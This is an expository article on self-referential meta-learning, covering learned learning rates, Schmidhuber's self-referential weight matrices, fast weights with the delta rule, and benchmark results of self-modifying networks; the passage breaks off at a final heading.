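# Self-referential meta-learning: neural networks that change their own learning rules without a separate outer optimizer

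## Background: learning to learn and the regress of levels

In self-referential meta-learning, one system learns a task and also changes its own learning procedure, including the parts that carry out those changes. In most machine learning, people write the learning procedure and it stays fixed. In ordinary meta-learning, or learning to learn, a second procedure, written by people, adjusts the first. Self-referential systems are meant to work without a separate second procedure.

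A neural network is a function whose output for each input depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights until the outputs are good, and this requires a way to measure how good they are. When every training example comes with a right answer, the usual measure is a loss, a number that shrinks as the outputs get closer to the right answers. When the network acts in an environment, such as a game, the measure is a reward, a number that the environment returns after an action, where higher is better.

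The standard way to lower a loss is gradient descent. The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, and then repeats. With $w_i$ for the weights at step $i$ and $f$ for the loss, the rule is

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \alpha \, \nabla f(w_i)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size. Training is slow if it is too small, but if it is too large, the steps overshoot and training never converges. A procedure that changes weights by a rule like this one is called an optimizer, and the settings that govern how it learns, such as $\alpha$, are called hyperparameters.

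### An optimizer on top of an optimizer

Somebody has to choose $\alpha$, usually by trial and error. But the loss depends on $\alpha$ as well as on the weights, so gradient descent can tune $\alpha$ too. Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent*, built optimizers on this principle. At each step a second optimizer first adjusts the learning rate, and the first optimizer then uses the new rate to adjust the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ turns out to be simple. It is minus the dot product of the last two weight gradients, which gives

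$$\alpha_{i+1} = \alpha_i + \kappa \, \nabla f(w_i) \cdot \nabla f(w_{i-1})$$

where $\kappa$ is the learning rate of the second optimizer. If two successive gradients point the same way, the last step was too timid and $\alpha$ grows. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot and $\alpha$ shrinks.

A single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$ has gradient $2w$. Suppose $w$ starts at 10 and $\kappa = 0.0001$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the first step moves $w$ to 8, and the product of the two gradients, $20 \times 16 = 320$, raises $\alpha$ to 0.132. If $\alpha = 0.9$, the first step crosses the minimum to $w = -8$, and the product, $20 \times (-16) = -320$, lowers $\alpha$ to 0.868.

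Chandra and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with a small network of one hidden layer. Trained by plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the network misclassified 8.99% of the test images. When a second optimizer tuned the rate, the error fell to 4.81%. The rate had climbed to about 0.077 by the end of training. Plain gradient descent run at that rate from the start reached an error of 5.44%, so most of the gain came from finding a better learning rate.

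The process that learns the task is the inner loop. Here it adjusts the weights. The outer loop adjusts how the inner loop learns, and here it adjusts $\alpha$. In this example the two loops advance together, one step each, on a single task. More often the outer loop is slower and ranges over many tasks, and Chen, Jose and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Limited Samples*, write that general form as a nested optimization. Call the hyperparameters $\theta$. For each of $K$ tasks, the inner loop trains a separate set of weights $\phi_k(\theta)$ on that task's training data. The outer loop then looks for

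$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k^{\text{val}}\big(\phi_k(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_k^{\text{val}}$ is the loss on data from task $k$ that the inner loop never saw. The held-out data matter. If both loops used the same examples, the outer loop could settle on a way of learning that fits those examples and fails on new tasks.

Most authors define meta-learning broadly enough to cover both cases. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adopts Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2010 definition, in which a meta-learning algorithm uses experience to change a learning algorithm so that the changed learner learns better from further experience than the original would. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between base learning, which sets a model's ordinary parameters, and meta-learning, which sets the hyperparameters.

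### The regress

The second optimizer has its own learning rate, $\kappa$, which a person picked in the example. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) still uses the same update, with a constant $\beta$ in place of $\kappa$, and calls it the meta learning rate. Learning $\kappa$ as well would take a third optimizer with its own rate, and so on up. Each learned level needs a level above to train it, and people design the top one. Chen and colleagues describe this in terms of inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to its data, and see "no end to this nesting of inductive biases". Their monograph also gives the example of model-agnostic meta-learning, a widely used method that learns initial weights from which a network can adapt to a new task in a few steps. The user sets both its inner and outer step sizes as constants.

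Counting the levels takes care because not every loop in a program is a level of learning. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) proposes asking what each loop learns, how it learns it and where it stores it. In a task made of repeated pulls on slot-machine arms, each pull may be one pass through a loop in the code. But the information gained from a pull is useful only for later pulls in the same episode, so the pulls are time steps of the episode and do not add another "meta".

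One option is to build the tower of optimizers, as Chandra and colleagues did. Somebody still has to pick the settings of the top optimizer, but in an interview in AIhub's *#NeurIPS2022 outstanding paper* (2022) they said that these hand-picked settings matter less and less as the tower grows. The evidence for this is decent. In an earlier version of the paper, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) stacked optimizers on the MNIST task and found that each added level reduced sensitivity to the initial step size by roughly a factor of ten, until the curves converged at five or six levels. In the 2022 version, a three-level tower gave reasonable results on image and text tasks across several orders of magnitude of starting learning rate, and each level added only 1–2% to the running time.

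But someone still has to set the top level, and learning rates that start far too high still wreck training before the upper levels can correct them. On networks larger than the MNIST one, upper rates that were too large made the computation diverge, so Chandra and colleagues started each level at a smaller value than the one below. They used much smaller upper values when the bottom rate started higher than when it started very low. Choosing between these values requires some knowledge of the bottom rate, which the tower was meant to make unnecessary.

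The final learning rate also depends on which optimizer people choose for the top level. On MNIST, it was 0.077 with plain gradient descent. With Adam, a more elaborate form of gradient descent, it was 0.454, about six times as high. A fresh run at 0.454 had an error of only 2.80%.

Levels can also interfere with each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that this sometimes stops learning, because each level learns from something that another keeps changing.

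There are two broad responses to the regress. The first, which nearly all practical meta-learning takes, is to accept a fixed top level and make it as simple and robust as possible. The second is to use one system for every level, so that whatever learns the task also changes how it learns and how it makes those changes.

### Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis

An early statement of the second response is Schmidhuber's (1987) diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms captures learning, so a system should also learn its methods of learning. It should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and he saw no reason to stop at the first meta-level. He proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves so that better ones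 can evolve. This requires a representation in which the system can inspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts, and "some kind of evolutionary pressure" to make the resulting organisation fit the environment.

The thesis proposed two routes. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, describes the first as genetic programming applied to itself. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by varying them and keeping the ones that work. In the first route, called Meta-Evolution, such programs were to evolve better methods of genetic programming, with further levels above that. The second route was a set of "self-referential associating learning mechanisms" that learn from payoffs. Schmidhuber implemented a small language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise. He reported in the thesis that the results showed no concrete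 case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were far too weak to make one likely.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates concrete work on self-improvement algorithms to Schmidhuber's thesis. Schmidhuber co-wrote that survey and so has a stake in the claim, but *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (Lu, Towers and Foerster, 2023), whose authors have no such stake, also traces the idea of self-referential meta-learning to the thesis. An earlier program, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could already modify its own problem-solving heuristics. According to Ren and colleagues, who follow the thesis on this point, its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive heuristics.

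### Terms of evolutionary search

Evolutionary search automates that person's job. It keeps a population, a set of versions of a system that exist at the same time. In each generation it scores every version, picks some as parents, and makes offspring by copying the parents with changes. These changes, called mutations, are usually random noise. Top-k selection makes the $k$ best-scoring versions parents and discards the rest. With a population of 100 and $k = 10$, each parent might produce ten offspring. With $k = 1$, the whole next generation descends from the best-scoring version. Hill climbing is a simpler method that makes one altered copy and keeps whichever of the two versions scores better.

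This process doesn't need a gradient. It is relevant to the regress because offspring can inherit more than task weights. Suppose each of the 100 networks has its own learning rate and passes it on with a little noise. Networks with bad rates learn poorly, score low and leave no offspring, so the learning rates in the population may improve even though nobody wrote an optimizer for them.

### Four things that can stay fixed

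Whether such a system still has an outer optimizer depends on which part of it one looks at. In any learning system, people may fix four things. The starting values are the initial weights and settings. The variation rule is whatever produces a changed version, which may be noise, gradient descent or the system itself. The selection rule determines which versions are kept, copied or run for longer. The score is the measured quantity used for selection, such as reward, loss or accuracy. In gradient descent, the score instead acts through the variation rule, because the weight changes are computed from the gradient of the loss, and selection is trivial because the newest weights always replace the old ones.

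The tower of optimizers learns only the learning rates, which are part of the variation rule. The rest of that rule is still human-designed gradient descent, and every level of the tower minimizes the same loss.

*A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a more radical design, in which a network can read and change all of its own weights while it runs, including the weights that control the reading and changing. This network is an ancestor of the self-referential weight matrix, which produces both an output and the update to itself. The variation rule is therefore part of the network during a run, but ordinary gradient descent trains the initial weights between runs, and the score is a conventional sum of squared errors. Schmidhuber wrote that there is "no way of making everything adaptive", because the system must always favour algorithms that lead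 to better evaluations, and it may not be allowed to change that rule.

So a claim that a system has "no outer optimizer" may be true of its variation rule but false of its selection rule. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022), for example, networks start from random weights and generate all of their own changes. A fixed scheme, fitness-monotonic execution, gives more running time to the versions that earn more reward. Unlike everything in the tower, these networks have no outside procedure prescribing how their weights should change. But people wrote the scheme that allocates running time, and the reward comes from outside. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the scheme should count as a minimal meta-optimizer.

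The score is the hardest of the four to give up. A system can take over its starting values and its entire variation rule while its target stays fixed by an external score that it cannot change. When the levels of learning are combined into one system, does the fixed target disappear, or does it move into the rule that decides which versions survive?

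## How a network can read and rewrite its own weights

In an ordinary neural network, an activation is the value a unit passes on at a given moment, and it changes with every input. A weight belongs to a connection between two units, and only the training procedure changes it. To change its own weights, a network needs a way for its activations to modify them. If the changes are to depend on the current weights, the network also needs a way to read those weights into its activations.

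### An address for every weight

*A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a recurrent network that can both read and rewrite its own weights. In a recurrent network, units receive each other's activations from the previous time step. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, from the same year, uses the same design. Every unit connects to every non-input unit, so a network with $n_I$ input units and $n_y$ other units has $n_{\text{conn}} = (n_I + n_y)\,n_y$ connections.

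Each connection $w_{ij}$ has an address, $\text{adr}(w_{ij})$, a string of zeros and ones that no other connection shares. The addresses need $\log_2 n_{\text{conn}}$ digits, rounded up. To read a weight, the network uses a group of non-input units called analysing units, one for each digit. Their activations at time $t$ form a vector $\text{ana}(t)$, and a special input unit called val receives

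$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\big(\lVert \text{ana}(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij}) \rVert^2\big)\, w_{ij}(t)$$

The function $g$ turns a squared distance into a number between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at distance zero and drops sharply to nearly 0 as the distance grows. Suppose the addresses have three digits and the analysing units show (0, 1, 1). The weight at address 011 is at distance zero, so it enters the sum in full. Every other address differs in at least one digit, so its weight contributes almost nothing, and val is approximately the weight at address 011.

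Writing works the same way. A second group, the modifying units, forms an address $\text{mod}(t)$, and one more output unit, $\Delta$, sets the size and sign of the change:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t) \rVert^2\big)$$

If the modifying units have the values (0, 1, 1) and $\Delta$ is −0.2, the weight at address 011 falls by 0.2 and the other weights barely change.

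The network also needs a measure of its performance, so each ordinary output has a corresponding input unit, called an eval unit. This unit receives the output's error from the previous time step, which is the desired output minus the actual one, or zero if that step had no target. Schmidhuber held each input pattern constant for several time steps so that the network could read and change some of its weights before the next pattern arrived.

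The network is self-referential because the connections leading into the analysing units, the modifying units and $\Delta$ also have addresses. It can therefore rewrite the weights that determine which weight it will rewrite next, and by how much. Schmidhuber argued that with enough units and enough time steps per pattern, such a network could in principle run any computable procedure that maps weights and errors to weight changes.

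The addressing apparatus uses a large share of the units in a small network. With 10 input units and 30 others, there are 1,200 connections, which need 11-digit addresses. Eleven analysing units, eleven modifying units and $\Delta$ use 23 of the 30 non-input units. This share shrinks as the network grows, because address length grows only with the logarithm of the number of connections. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 other units has 1.1 million connections and needs 43 such units.

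Training takes the most computation. Since the network may have rewritten any of its weights, gradient descent has to track how every current weight depends on every starting weight. This requires $n_{\text{conn}}^2$ derivatives, all of which change at every time step, and updating them also involves the digits of the addresses. Each time step therefore takes $O(n_{\text{conn}}^2 \log n_{\text{conn}})$ operations, however long the sequence is. For the network with 1,200 connections, this is 1.44 million derivatives and roughly 16 million operations per step.

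Schmidhuber also expected the error to have many local minima, settings from which every small change increases the error although much better settings exist elsewhere. The narrow peak of $g$ makes reads clean but probably adds to the difficulty, because $g$ is nearly flat away from the peak and the gradient there carries little information about which address would have been better.

Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and ran no trials. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993), a shorter version with the same equations, also left experiments for the future. The 1993 papers therefore show that a network can have access to all of its weights and that the whole system has an exact gradient. It was still an open question whether gradient descent would ever find a useful self-modifying procedure in it.

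Schmidhuber, who invented the scheme, criticized it in the *Meta-Levels* paper. He remarked that he could not tell each of his $10^{15}$ synapses to adopt a certain value, and could at most affect them indirectly, for instance by creating "keys" and "entries" to be associated with each other. Later self-referential networks change their weights in this indirect way.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

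Networks that rewrite their own weights build on an earlier technique that used two networks. In *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber, one network learns to produce weight changes for a second network. The second network's weights are called fast because they can change at every time step. Gradient descent sets the first network's slow weights during training, and they stay fixed afterward. The pair is now called a fast weight programmer because the slow network in effect writes the program that the fast network runs.

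A weight matrix is usually too big for another network to output entry by entry. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe how the network can instead output two vectors, $v$ and $k$, and use their outer product. The outer product $v \otimes k$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i k_j$. For example, if $v = (2, 5)$ and $k = (0, 1, 0)$, the outer product has the rows (0, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 0). Adding it to a matrix of zeros and multiplying the result by $k$ gives (2, 5), so the matrix has stored the value $v$ under the key $k$. To use the matrix as a memory, the slow network produces a key and a value when it writes, and a third vector, the query, when it reads.

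Simply adding outer products makes the memory return wrong values when a key comes up twice. As Irie and Gershman point out, storing the same pair again doubles the stored value, here to (4, 10). If a different value arrives for an old key, the memory returns the sum of the two. The memory also fills up, because keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, and a space with $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ directions that are all at right angles to one another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, concluded that a network reading long sequences has to be able to replace old entries, and they gave it a rule for doing so.

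That rule is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced in 1960 for training simple networks. The network first reads out the value $\bar v = W_{t-1}\phi(k)$ currently stored under the key. It then writes only part of the difference between the new value and the old one:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta\,(v - \bar v) \otimes \phi(k)$$

The slow network generates a new write strength $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each input. The function $\phi$ is softmax, which exponentiates each entry of a vector and divides by the total, so the entries are positive and sum to one. Suppose the key puts all its weight on one entry, the stored value is 4 and the new value is 10. The memory then holds 7 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 10 if $\beta = 1$. If the new value equals the stored one, the memory doesn't change, so storing a pair twice no longer does any damage.

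The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on the loss $\frac{1}{2}\lVert v - W\phi(k)\rVert^2$, with $\beta$ as the learning rate. The network therefore runs an inner loop of gradient descent while it processes its input. The slow network supplies both the training example (the key as input, the value as target) and the learning rate.

*Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (2023) gives stability as the reason for softmax. Reading the same key again after an update returns

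$$\bar v + \beta\,\lVert\phi(k)\rVert^2\,(v - \bar v)$$

so the stored value moves a fraction $\beta\lVert\phi(k)\rVert^2$ of the way to its target. When the entries of the key are positive and sum to one, its squared length is at most 1, and the update cannot overshoot. A raw key of (2, 0) with $\beta = 0.9$ would give a fraction of 3.6. The error after the update would be 2.6 times as large as before, with the opposite sign, and it would grow with every repetition.

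Later designs deliberately allow some overshoot. Irie and Gershman recommend scaling keys to length 1 and letting $\beta$ go up to 2. A $\beta$ between 1 and 2 moves the stored value past its target without increasing the error. The extra range helps with tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd, because a stored value can flip its sign each time a one appears.

Rules of this kind are in use today. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a family that includes DeltaNet (the network of Schlag and colleagues), Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and DeltaProduct. Much of the interest comes from a link to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps the keys and values of everything it has read and compares each new query with all the keys. Schlag and colleagues showed that removing the softmax from this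 comparison leaves exactly a fast weight memory with the additive rule.

But a DeltaNet changes only its fast weights during a run. The slow matrix that produces the keys, values and write strengths is fixed once training ends, so the network cannot improve how it programs the fast weights. A 2021 design called the DeltaDelta Net added a third network to program the slow one. That brings back the regress from the tower of optimizers, since the topmost network still has a fixed matrix.

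### One matrix that updates itself

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the slow and fast networks into a single matrix. The input $x_t$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ entries and the output $y_t$ has $d_{\text{out}}$. The matrix $W$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ columns and $d_{\text{out}} + 2d_{\text{in}} + 1$ rows, and at each step it goes through four equations:

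$$y_t,\, k_t,\, q_t,\, \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t)$$

$$v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

The first equation is a single multiplication, and the rows of its result are divided into the ordinary output, a key, a query and a raw learning rate. The second and third equations retrieve what the matrix holds under the key and under the query. The fourth is the delta rule again, which moves the content under the key towards the content under the query. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps the raw learning rate to a value between 0 and 1.

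In a DeltaNet, the slow network produces the new value directly. The self-referential matrix $W$ cannot do this, because the value needs one entry for every row of $W$, which makes it as long as the entire result of the first equation and too long to be one part of it. Instead, $W$ produces a query with only $d_{\text{in}}$ entries, and feeding the query back through $W$ gives a value of full length. Irie and colleagues call the key and query the modifier-key and the analyser-query, after the modifying and analysing units of 1993.

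The matrix has no counterpart to the eval units, so it receives error information only if the input includes it. In their image classification tasks, Irie and colleagues fed in the correct labels along with the pictures. Without some feedback in the input, the matrix would still change itself at every step, but it would have no information to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

In practice they used four learning rates instead of one. The matrix then has $d_{\text{out}} + 2d_{\text{in}} + 4$ rows, and each of the blocks that produce $y$, $q$, $k$ and $\beta$ has a rate of its own. For the block $W^y$, which produces the output, the update is

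$$W^y_t = W^y_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_{y,t})\,\big(W^y_{t-1}\phi(q_t) - W^y_{t-1}\phi(k_t)\big) \otimes \phi(k_t)$$

and the other three blocks follow the same pattern. With separate rates, the matrix can revise its answers quickly while it revises its way of learning slowly, or the other way round. The key and the query are still common to all four blocks.

Merging the networks makes training slower. The slow weights of a DeltaNet do not change during a run, so a computer can work out the keys for a whole stretch of input at once, and a parallel training method exists. In the self-referential matrix, each key depends on the previous update, so the steps must run in order. Irie and Gershman judge that self-reference widens the range of computations such a network can perform but makes training inefficient. This may be why the delta-rule family has spread mostly in the version with fixed slow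 weights.

### One update worked by hand

A matrix with two inputs and one output is small enough to work through on paper. It has six rows: one for the output $y$, two for the query, two for the key and one for the learning rate. The example uses the version with a single learning rate. It also applies softmax to the input, as Irie and colleagues did in their reinforcement learning runs but not in their supervised tasks.

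Let the input be $x = (0, 0)$, which softmax turns into (0.5, 0.5). The row for $y$ is (1, 0), the first query row is $(2\ln 3,\, 0)$, the second key row is $(\ln 3,\, \ln 3)$, and the other three rows are zero. The first multiplication gives an output of 0.5, a query of $(\ln 3,\, 0)$, or about (1.099, 0), a key of about (0, 1.099), and a raw learning rate of 0.

Softmax turns the query into (0.75, 0.25) and the key into (0.25, 0.75), and the sigmoid turns the raw rate of 0 into 0.5. The network then multiplies its weight matrix by the query and by the key, which gives each row two readings. Each row changes by half the difference between its readings, times the key (0.25, 0.75).

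| Row | Weights before | Read with query | Read with key | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | (1.0625, 0.1875) |
| $q_1$ | (2.197, 0) | 1.648 | 0.549 | (2.335, 0.412) |
| $q_2$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| $k_1$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| $k_2$ | (1.099, 1.099) | 1.099 | 1.099 | (1.099, 1.099) |
| $\beta$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

For the row $y$, half the difference is 0.25. Multiplied by (0.25, 0.75), this gives a change of (0.0625, 0.1875).

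When the matrix receives the same input again, its output is 0.625 instead of 0.5. The first entry of the query has also risen, from 1.099 to 1.373. The matrix uses the softmax of the query to read its next target, and this is now about (0.798, 0.202) instead of (0.75, 0.25). The second update raises the output to about 0.745. If the row $q_1$ had kept its old values, the same step would have raised the output only to 0.734. The difference of about 0.01 arises because the first update also changed how the matrix updates itself.

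The four rows that did not move show a limit of the method. The new value and the old one are both read from the same matrix, so $v - \bar v = W(\phi(q) - \phi(k))$, and a row can only change in proportion to what it already contains. A row of zeros gives zero for every key and stays zero, so a matrix of all zeros could never start to change. The fast weights of a DeltaNet can start at zero because their new values come from the slow network. A self-referential matrix produces its own new values, so much depends on its starting weights.

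### Setting a million weights with a thousand activations

A square matrix that connects $N$ units to $N$ units has $N^2$ weights, but the layer has only $N$ activations with which to set them. With $N = 1{,}000$, that is a thousand activations for a million weights. In 1993, in a footnote to the *Meta-Levels* paper, Schmidhuber considered giving every connection its own analysing unit. He rejected the idea because each added unit brings further connections, so there would always be more weights than units. In theory, a single activation with unlimited precision could encode changes to every weight at once, but he pointed out that no practical system has such precision.

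Kirsch and Schmidhuber observed that any system that updates all of its own variables, and whose parts are all connected, must use some variables more than once in computing the update. They call this variable sharing, and the proof is by counting. Suppose a system must compute $n$ new values from its $n$ variables. If it uses each variable only once, each new value depends on exactly one old variable. If any new value depends on two, the total number of uses exceeds $n$, so at least one variable must be used more than once.

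The 1993 network reuses the same few modifying units for every weight, one after another. The network with 1,200 connections would need at least 1,200 time steps to rewrite all of them if it picked out one at a time. An outer product can change the whole matrix in a single step, because each entry of the key helps change a whole column and each entry of the value helps change a whole row. It turns $M + N$ numbers into $M \times N$ changes, so two vectors of 1,000 entries can adjust a million weights.

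The changes made in one step are linked, though, because every row of an outer product is a multiple of the key. In the example above, the key was (0.25, 0.75), so both rows that moved did so in the ratio 1 to 3. To change only one weight, the network would need a key and a value difference that are each zero in all but one place, and softmax never produces an exact zero. The newer network can change all its weights at once, but it can't easily change a single weight as the 1993 network could, so more detailed changes have to build up over several steps.

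Besides outer products, Kirsch and Schmidhuber mention computing each weight's update from its address with one formula for all weights, and building a network out of many small recurrent networks that share their weights and pass messages to each other. For their own experiments, they adapted the mechanism of Irie and colleagues, replacing softmax with tanh, which squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1.

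### What the network cannot rewrite

Even a network that can read and rewrite all its weights has parts that it cannot change. In the 1993 design, people fixed the addresses, the function $g$ and the equations for activating, reading and writing. In the self-referential weight matrix, they fixed the four equations. The matrix generates its own key, query and learning rate, but it cannot replace the delta rule with another rule, make two updates for one input, push its learning rate above 1 or add a row to itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the architecture of their network is "still hard-coded" and suggest that later systems might add and remove their own neurons.

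How much this matters is open to argument. Schmidhuber argued that the 1993 network's fixed equations need not restrict what it can learn to do, much as a fixed processor can run any program that fits in its memory. That is true in principle, given enough units and time, but the form of the rule matters more in a network of practical size, as the zero rows show. So of the four things that people may fix in a learning system, the self-referential matrix takes over only part of the variation rule. It controls what goes into each change, within a form that people set.

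Most working versions are only partly self-referential. Irie and colleagues replaced one kind of layer in a larger network with their matrix. The other layers, including those that process images, had ordinary weights that stayed fixed after training. They saw no obstacle in principle to replacing those layers too, but the image-processing ones would have needed special code.

Some later designs constrain the self-updates. The softmax argument for stability assumes that the target of an update stays fixed, but in a self-referential matrix the target shifts with the weights, so a change can reinforce itself. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts HOPE to vision. HOPE is a recent architecture whose self-referential part couples five memories, for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention. Unrestrained self-updates created a stability problem in the vision networks, so *VisionHOPE* adds a scheme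 that controls the step size, and the network generates its own updates within limits that people set.

The initial weights and the loss also come from outside. In the self-referential weight matrix, gradient descent on an ordinary loss sets the initial weights $W_0$, but the four equations don't include that loss. During a run, the delta rule moves the content under a self-generated key towards the content under a self-generated query, whether or not this helps with the task. The updates are useful only to the extent that training has found initial weights that make them so. Irie and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the self-modifications will preserve the training objective in the long run.

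## What self-modifying networks trained by gradient descent have achieved

Irie and colleagues used gradient descent to find starting weights from which a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) makes useful changes to itself. During training, the matrix receives a sequence of inputs and updates itself after each one, producing a chain of matrices $W_0, W_1, \ldots, W_T$. A loss measures the error in the outputs along the way, such as the error in classifying an image. Every update is differentiable, so backpropagation through the whole chain can calculate how the loss depends on $W_0$. Gradient descent then changes $W_0$ by a small step, and the next run starts from the new value.

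After training, $W_0$ stays fixed and only the self-modifications continue. The matrix returns to $W_0$ at the start of each episode (one game, or one sequence of labelled pictures), so the network loses any better way of learning it found in the previous one. Only the changes gradient descent makes during training carry over from episode to episode. The outer loop therefore still sets the starting values on which all the self-modifications depend, though it doesn't prescribe the modifications themselves. Schmidhuber's 1993 network had the same arrangement.

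Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) also learns starting weights, but it uses gradient descent to adapt them to each new task. The starting weights of a self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) must encode both how the network first attempts the task and how it then revises that attempt.

### Learning from a few labelled pictures

Irie and colleagues first tested the matrix on few-shot classification. In each episode, the network receives one or five labelled pictures from each of five classes that did not occur in training, and then has to classify a new picture. The classes are numbered at random in each episode, so the network has to learn the labels from the examples it is given. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The pictures came from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, a set of colour photographs.

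The SRWM performed about as well as DeltaNet, whose slow weights stay fixed during a run. On Omniglot with one example per class, the SRWM classified 97.4% correctly and DeltaNet 97.2%. On Mini-ImageNet, both reached 47.0% with one example per class, while with five the SRWM reached 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. The SRWM had 3.6 million trainable weights, compared with DeltaNet's 5.5 million. MAML did slightly better than both on all three tests, and HyperTransformer, a network designed for few-shot learning, reached 53.8% on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 67.1% with five.

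These results show that one matrix can replace separate slow and fast networks, but they don't show a benefit from self-reference. Training was unreliable. In many configurations, some random starts never got above 20%. The published error margins measure variation across test episodes, not across training runs.

### A change of dataset in mid-stream

On a single task, a network gains little by changing how it learns, so the next experiment switched tasks during the run. The network classified a stream of pictures and received each correct label one step late. After 74 steps, the stream changed from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet without warning. Accuracy dropped at the switch, then recovered as labels for the new pictures came in. On Mini-ImageNet, the SRWM averaged 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. On Omniglot, they were nearly equal, at 92.3% and 92.2%.

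The SRWM's lead over DeltaNet on Mini-ImageNet probably owes little to the matrix revising its way of learning when the task changed, though Irie and colleagues took this result as evidence of rapid adaptation. The lead was 2.9 points when Mini-ImageNet came second. When they reversed the order, so that Mini-ImageNet came before any switch, the SRWM scored 53.5% and DeltaNet 50.7%, a lead of 2.8 points. Nearly all of the advantage was therefore present without a switch. The SRWM did make a real gain, because it was better at learning Mini-ImageNet after joint training on both datasets. Omniglot offers weak evidence that the switch mattered, since the SRWM's lead there grew from 0.1 to 0.7 points when Omniglot came second.

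### Six games

The largest test used ProcGen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, so researchers can test networks on levels they have never played. Irie and colleagues trained each network on six games at once for 300 million steps, with 200 training levels per game, and tested it on three other sets of 200 levels. They trained every network three times. One of the comparison networks, "Fake SR", was the SRWM with its self-modification removed.

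| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward (no memory) | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| Fake SR | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| SRWM, changes erased at fixed intervals | 28.5 (1.2) | 16.1 (2.2) |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
| SRWM | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |

The scores are normalized averages over the six games, with standard deviations in brackets. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network with fixed weights that stores memory in its activations. These games are known not to require memory, and the LSTM did no better than the feed-forward network on new levels. This makes it less likely that the fast-weight networks scored higher only because they remembered earlier frames, although Irie and colleagues concede that self-modification and memory are hard to separate.

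Rewriting weights during play clearly helped. The SRWM scored 20.0 on new levels, while an otherwise identical network with frozen weights scored 15.3. The SRWM and DeltaNet differed by 1.4 points, with spreads of 1.8 and 1.7 respectively, so three training runs cannot establish that self-reference adds anything here.

The fourth row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Irie and colleagues reset the matrix to $W_0$ every 50 steps instead of at the end of each game, and the network's score fell to about that of the network that never changed itself. The useful changes therefore build up over more than 50 steps, even though the gradient reached back only 50 steps in training and Irie and colleagues had been unsure whether the updates would stay stable over whole games.

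The gains came mostly from two of the games. In Bigfish, the SRWM scored 9.0 on new levels and Fake SR scored 4.7. When Irie and colleagues trained networks on Bigfish alone, the network without self-modification scored 15.8, about as well as those with it. Self-modification thus recovered some of the performance a network loses when it plays six games from one set of starting weights. DeltaNet achieved much of the same improvement, scoring 7.8. In Leaper and Plunder, self-modification made no difference.

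### What the tests say about higher orders of learning

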